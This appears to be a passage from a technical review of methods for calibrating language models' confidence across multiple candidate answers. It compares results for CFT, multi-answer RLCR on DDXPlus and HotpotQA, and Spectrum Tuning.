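A model's calibration on its favoured answer can improve while its probabilities for the other answers are still wrong. When Xiao and colleagues measured calibration error across every option on the training subjects, CFT had a higher error than a single temperature for all four models (0.080 against 0.036 for Olmo). On ARC-Challenge, CFT had the lower error for three of the four.

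Ye and colleagues' forecaster comes closer to a solution when the possible outcomes are listed in advance, because its Brier score covers the probability of every outcome. For open questions, the multi-answer method of Puri and colleagues comes closest. It trains a model to write three different answers with a confidence for each, and the reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty over the three.

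On DDXPlus, a set of medical cases with several acceptable diagnoses each, the method scored 0.77 for covering those diagnoses, compared with 0.65 for three separate samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. Calibration error over the listed answers was 0.04, compared with 0.10 when the reward ignored confidence. But the first answer on the list was acceptable 43% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary RLCR.

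The reward counts a diagnosis as right if it appears on the list of acceptable ones, so these confidences measure how likely a diagnosis is to be on that list, not how likely the patient is to have the disease. A model could correctly give both appendicitis and a kidney stone 90%.

Each modified HotpotQA question has only one right answer, so the model's confidences in its three answers should add up to no more than 1. The calibration error for its top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for ordinary RLCR. Puri and colleagues found that the three confidences tended to add up to 1, even though the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. The model had learned to give alternatives, but it left too little probability for answers it didn't list.

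Spectrum Tuning can restore a model's ability to spread probability over many answers when the training data show how often each should appear, but a factual question usually comes with only its correct answer. Training with a proper scoring rule can still teach a model the right probabilities from many such questions. But none of these studies compares the probabilities that the trained model and the original base model give to less likely answers, so the models may have learned new probabilities instead of recovering the old ones.
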